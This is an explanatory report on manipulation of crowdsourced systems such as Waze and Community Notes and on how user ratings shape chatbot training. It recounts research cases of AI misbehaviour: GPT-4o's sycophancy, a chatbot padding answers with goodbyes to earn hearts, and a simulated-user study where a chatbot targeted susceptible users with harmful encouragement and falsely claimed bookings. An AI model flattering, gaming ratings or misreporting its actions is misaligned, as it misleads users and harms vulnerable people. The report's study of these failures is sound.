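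A system that ranks accounts well can still flag many honest users as fake. To calculate error rates, the researchers treated the lowest 10% of accounts as fake, which is reasonable for a test where 9% are. In a city with 100,000 honest users and 100 fakes, the lowest 10% would contain about 10,000 accounts, and at least 99% of them would be honest. The researchers suggest that Waze could instead use a trust score cutoff or check accounts by hand.

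### What has happened since

Waze said in April 2016 that it had added safeguards and that no similar attacks had occurred outside tests, according to Sophos' *How to prevent snoops from stalking you in Waze with ghost drivers* (2016). Waze was responding to the related finding that simulated cars could follow real users, so its statement is weak evidence about false traffic jams. It then began requiring text-message verification for some features and removed data that made drivers easy to track. Wang et al. still got a simulated phone through the verification, as they report in *Ghost Riders*, a later version of the study. They also recommended their Wi-Fi method to Waze, but they don't report that Waze adopted it.

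Outside research, suspected manipulation mostly involves real people. *To Save Mobile Crowdsourcing from Cheap-talk* (2023) cites press reports that residents tried to keep Waze's traffic off their streets and that Miami police allegedly flooded the app with false police sightings. Malwarebytes' *Google Maps* (2020) describes how the artist Simon Weckert walked through Berlin with a cart of 99 phones, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. Linking phones by Wi-Fi wouldn't have stopped this, because the phones were real and reported their true locations.

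*PRADA* (2024) considers how fake requests for directions could also mislead a navigation service, making it expect traffic that never comes and send real drivers elsewhere. Detection remains difficult. For networks in which vehicles exchange data directly, *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Khan, Utsho and Jahan, 2026) reports that existing methods often flag honest vehicles whose routes overlap with fake ones. These methods also work poorly where vehicles and roadside equipment are sparse.

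### What each defence stops and whom it excludes

Every defence leaves some attacks possible and puts some honest people at a disadvantage:

| Defence | Mainly stops | Doesn't stop | Honest contributors at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned rights to contribute | New throwaway accounts | Groups that patiently build a good record | Newcomers and people who often disagree with the consensus |
| Proof of presence | Software that imitates phones | Real phones that someone uses to mislead | Drivers who rarely meet other users or refuse Wi-Fi access |
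| Anomaly detection | Accounts that repeatedly act together | Small groups that act once | People who react to the same event, and very active volunteers |
| Delay | Short bursts of false ratings | Groups that keep voting | Witnesses of urgent events |
| Audit against independent data | False reports from any source | False reports that no record can contradict | People in places without records |

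Community Notes relies heavily on earned rights. It gives more weight to raters who are good at predicting which notes people with different viewpoints will find helpful, according to a 2024 copy of Community Notes' *contributor scores*. Under the same rules, ratings made after a note first gets a verdict usually don't affect the rater's record, but they still affect the note. Someone who joins a campaign against a displayed note therefore risks little, and Chuai and colleagues found that opponents' ratings turn more negative after a note is displayed.

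A cautious operator can reduce a person's influence instead of excluding them. Wang and colleagues suggest that Waze give less weight to people who refuse Wi-Fi access, and to new accounts until they have made a trip and met other users. The restriction on a new account might last a day for a city commuter, but it could last much longer for someone in a remote village, where one driver's report may be the only information about a blocked road.

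Anomaly detection has the opposite problem, because it can penalise people for agreeing. Most bursts of complaints around the British landfill, for example, occurred because the gas had arrived. X's recalculation without the most active 0.1% of raters would leave out about 1,150 of the 1.15 million people in its data, who may include both manipulators and its most dedicated volunteers. Ignoring conflicting reports is no solution either, because attackers could then suppress honest drivers' reports by contradicting them, as Wang and colleagues point out.

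Delaying publication is a more practical defense against manipulation for Community Notes than for Waze, where an accident warning is of little use if it arrives an hour late. X holds back some notes that have just reached the threshold while it collects more ratings, which gives honest raters time to outvote a small group. But Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, and by then most people who will see the post have already seen it.

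Of these defences, only an audit also deals with honest bias, because it checks the report rather than the person who sent it. In Waze's simple version, drivers who pass the location of a reported hazard can mark it as "not there", although fake drivers can do this too. Road cameras or sensors would provide a more independent check. But if Waze rejected all reports that cameras or sensors couldn't check, it would lose those from roads without such equipment, where it needs drivers most.

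Community Notes could have used county records to settle the Los Angeles rumour within hours, but someone would have to decide which records count and when they override the raters. X designed the system to avoid giving anyone that authority. People who distrust election officials might also reject the correction for the same reason they rejected the notes.

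## User ratings, expert testers and public input in chatbot training

On Community Notes, volunteers' ratings determine which notes the public sees, under a formula that anyone can inspect. Chatbot developers also collect ratings from the public, but use them to train their models, and each company decides how much the ratings count. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in training ChatGPT and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

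### How a rating becomes a reward

Developers collect ratings in two main forms. Some ask people, often paid annotators, to compare answers to the same question. Others count the reactions that users leave, such as a thumbs-up. People can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer first trains a reward model to predict the ratings. For comparisons, a common formula is

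P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with real users of Meta's chatbot, who can mark an answer with a heart. They do so for about 0.1% of answers. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had a heart, to predict whether an answer would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, which separate reward models scored, but the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts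 from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about three more hearts per 10,000 answers. The third version gained these hearts by sometimes including a goodbye in every message, even when the user was still talking.

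This happened because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive one. In the training data, every answer without a heart is also a zero, although most satisfied users don't react. The reward model therefore learned when people react as well as what they like, much as a flood model trained on news reports learns where the reporters are. It was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

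### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they need a different answer.

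OpenAI doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how small changes can add up. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 12% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 24% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 36% | 0.69 | 0.71 |

If three changes each moved 12% of the weight to user ratings, the candid answer would still score higher in a test of any one change, and the flattering answer would win only when the changes were combined. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial by itself. But OpenAI reports no test that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so it remains uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

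Before the launch, OpenAI's new model did well in offline evaluations, which score answers to a fixed set of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. Some of the company's expert testers, experienced staff who try out each model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy evaluation. The company had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' favourable response, and it launched the model.

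The users' response was weaker evidence than it seemed because the A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings. Such a model should get better ratings whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' impressions were a more independent check because they didn't depend on the ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

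OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account of 2 May, it promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give the testers' impressions more weight, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models before launch.

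It is hard to judge from one case how much weight the testers' doubts deserve, because they may also have doubts about harmless updates. Suppose they doubt 80% of harmful updates and 40% of harmless ones, and one update in ten is harmful. Their doubts then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise the chance of harm from 10% to only 18%. That would justify further testing before launch, but hardly cancelling the update. OpenAI could estimate the real rates by recording the testers' verdicts before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

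### What OpenAI measured afterwards

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In offline evaluations, the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

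These reductions are large, and the baseline was not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn. But the offline figures may be too favourable. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and evaluation, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the method detects. The A/B tests are more convincing because they covered ordinary conversations, though OpenAI calls those results preliminary.

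### How much flattery comes from ratings

Two studies from autumn 2026 question whether human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. In the first, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human choices between chatbot answers. They used an AI grader to rate how much each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't flattery. The grader matched the majority human verdict on 92% of the 299 examples used to check it.

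The gap in this table is how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

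The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. But users of Chatbot Arena, who probably most resemble people leaving a thumbs-up on ChatGPT, clearly favoured agreeable answers when their moral claims were wrong. The annotators for Community Alignment, a project to study differences in values, slightly preferred answers that agreed less. A developer can therefore reduce the preference for agreement by changing whom it asks for feedback and how it asks.

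The second study, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open models. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on preferences. After this imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

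This is good evidence that sycophancy can develop without preference training. It doesn't settle what happened to GPT-4o, because the three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters and the study didn't test thumbs ratings from a deployed chatbot. A new reward signal can also make a model more sycophantic even if most of its sycophancy came from earlier training stages.

### Satisfied users who come to harm

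A rating reflects what the user knows soon after reading the answer. For example, someone who asks whether to confront a friend can immediately tell whether the answer was supportive, but can't yet know whether the friendship will survive.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people who discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic answers 0.38 points higher for quality on the study's scale, and these answers made them more willing to use the chatbot again. The answers also left them 1.08 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship. The other person in the conflict, who bears part of this harm, does not rate the answer.

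Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgment, or lead the user to act against their values. These conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

The ratings differed when the conversation showed signs that the harm had occurred. When users had apparently acted or made judgments against their own values, their ratings were well below average, and many expressed regret. When they had apparently come to believe something false, their ratings were still above average. People can report harm they notice, but someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it.

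Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The study can't show that the risky content caused the good ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful as the answers overall. Unlike users, who appeared to prefer harmful answers, the model neither favoured nor avoided them.

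OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with harms that people later regret, but it would do less for people who never discover that the chatbot misled them. Return visits are also an imperfect measure. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts were more likely to come back, but people who have become dependent on a chatbot also come back.

### Models that treat susceptible users differently

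An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, users told a chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and another language model generated their ratings. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. After several rounds of training on the ratings, the chatbot encouraged the 2% to give in and still gave the others sound advice. It could tell them apart by the background information that came with each conversation.

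Invented ratings show why training leads there. Suppose susceptible users give encouragement an average rating of 0.9 and sound advice 0.3, while everyone else gives encouragement 0.1 and sound advice 0.8:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.790 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 0.802 |

Targeting earns the highest rating, so training favours it. A developer who looks only at the average would see a slight improvement.

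Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and both worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool. The chatbot had originally learned to tell users falsely that it had made the booking. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

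The experiment shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it happens with real users. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour. The main test described the susceptible ones as gullible or overdependent, although results were similar without that description. Han and colleagues' later test with real users produced needless goodbyes, which are far less serious, but they did not check whether vulnerable people were treated differently. Malicious users can also alter a model by giving it false feedback.

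Newer evidence shows that chatbots respond to information about the user even without such training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a user's profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also increased it, so tailoring answers to the individual doesn't fully explain the effect. As chatbots store more about their users, developers will need to test them with realistic profiles, because a test without one would miss this effect.

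### Public votes on a chatbot's rules

Developers can also ask people which rules a chatbot should follow. This is slower than collecting thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but participants can consider how a chatbot should treat everyone instead of judging one answer to their own question.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, gathered public input for chatbot training in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that it excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. After the researchers removed duplicate,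 irrelevant and offensive statements, 275 remained.

Polis grouped participants by how they voted and found two groups. The researchers then calculated each statement's group-aware consensus by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. As with the bridging algorithm in Community Notes, a statement needs support from both sides. Suppose the larger group has two thirds of the participants:

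| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

Statement 1 would win a simple vote, but only Statement 2 would have become a rule. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, the list of principles it uses to train Claude. The cut-off score was 0.723.

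*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller voting group considerably but does little for minorities within a group. If 5% of all participants, all in the smaller group, rejected a statement and everyone else agreed, the consensus would be 0.85 and the statement would pass easily.

The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model uses instructions like this to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace human ratings in training the chatbot to be harmless. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

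About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who tried both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. Some of this difference could be due to chance, since there was only one model per constitution.

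The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less closely across the political spectrum. The researchers think it more often declined to give an opinion, which would be consistent with the participants' request for an impartial chatbot. It gave more information on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

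These differences suggest that the public's rules affected the model, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow specific principles. The process also didn't specify what the model should do when two principles conflict.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to compare public preferences with the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec, so OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec's rules.

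The participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the rules. OpenAI had also trained the model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

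OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals for changing the Model Spec. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as the importance participants gave to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one researcher can't read the responses of a much larger group.

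Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. In the American exercise, a statement became a rule if its score was high enough, whereas OpenAI kept the final decision. One reason to do so is that a participant who judges one political message can't see the risk of sending tailored versions to millions of people. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it reports no resulting change in a model's behaviour. It describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism that it is investing in.

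### Letting outsiders define a good answer

People can also help write the tests for a chatbot, which can be more specific than rules. For example, health workers in a rural district could write down questions their patients ask and list what a safe answer must include, such as the nearest clinic that treats snakebites. A developer could score a model on these questions before and after changing it. The health workers would have to keep some questions out of the training data to show that the model had learned more than the answers to the questions it was trained on.

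Participants in OpenAI's exercise did part of this by writing their own criteria for scoring answers. OpenAI used the criteria to propose changes to the Model Spec, but it does not report before-and-after scores on those criteria.

OpenAI's work with clinicians offers better evidence that outside expertise can change a model. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI was asking clinicians to comment on its definitions of worrying conversations and on its evaluation methods. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI doesn't separate the experts' contribution from the update's other changes, so the figure doesn't measure how much their advice added.
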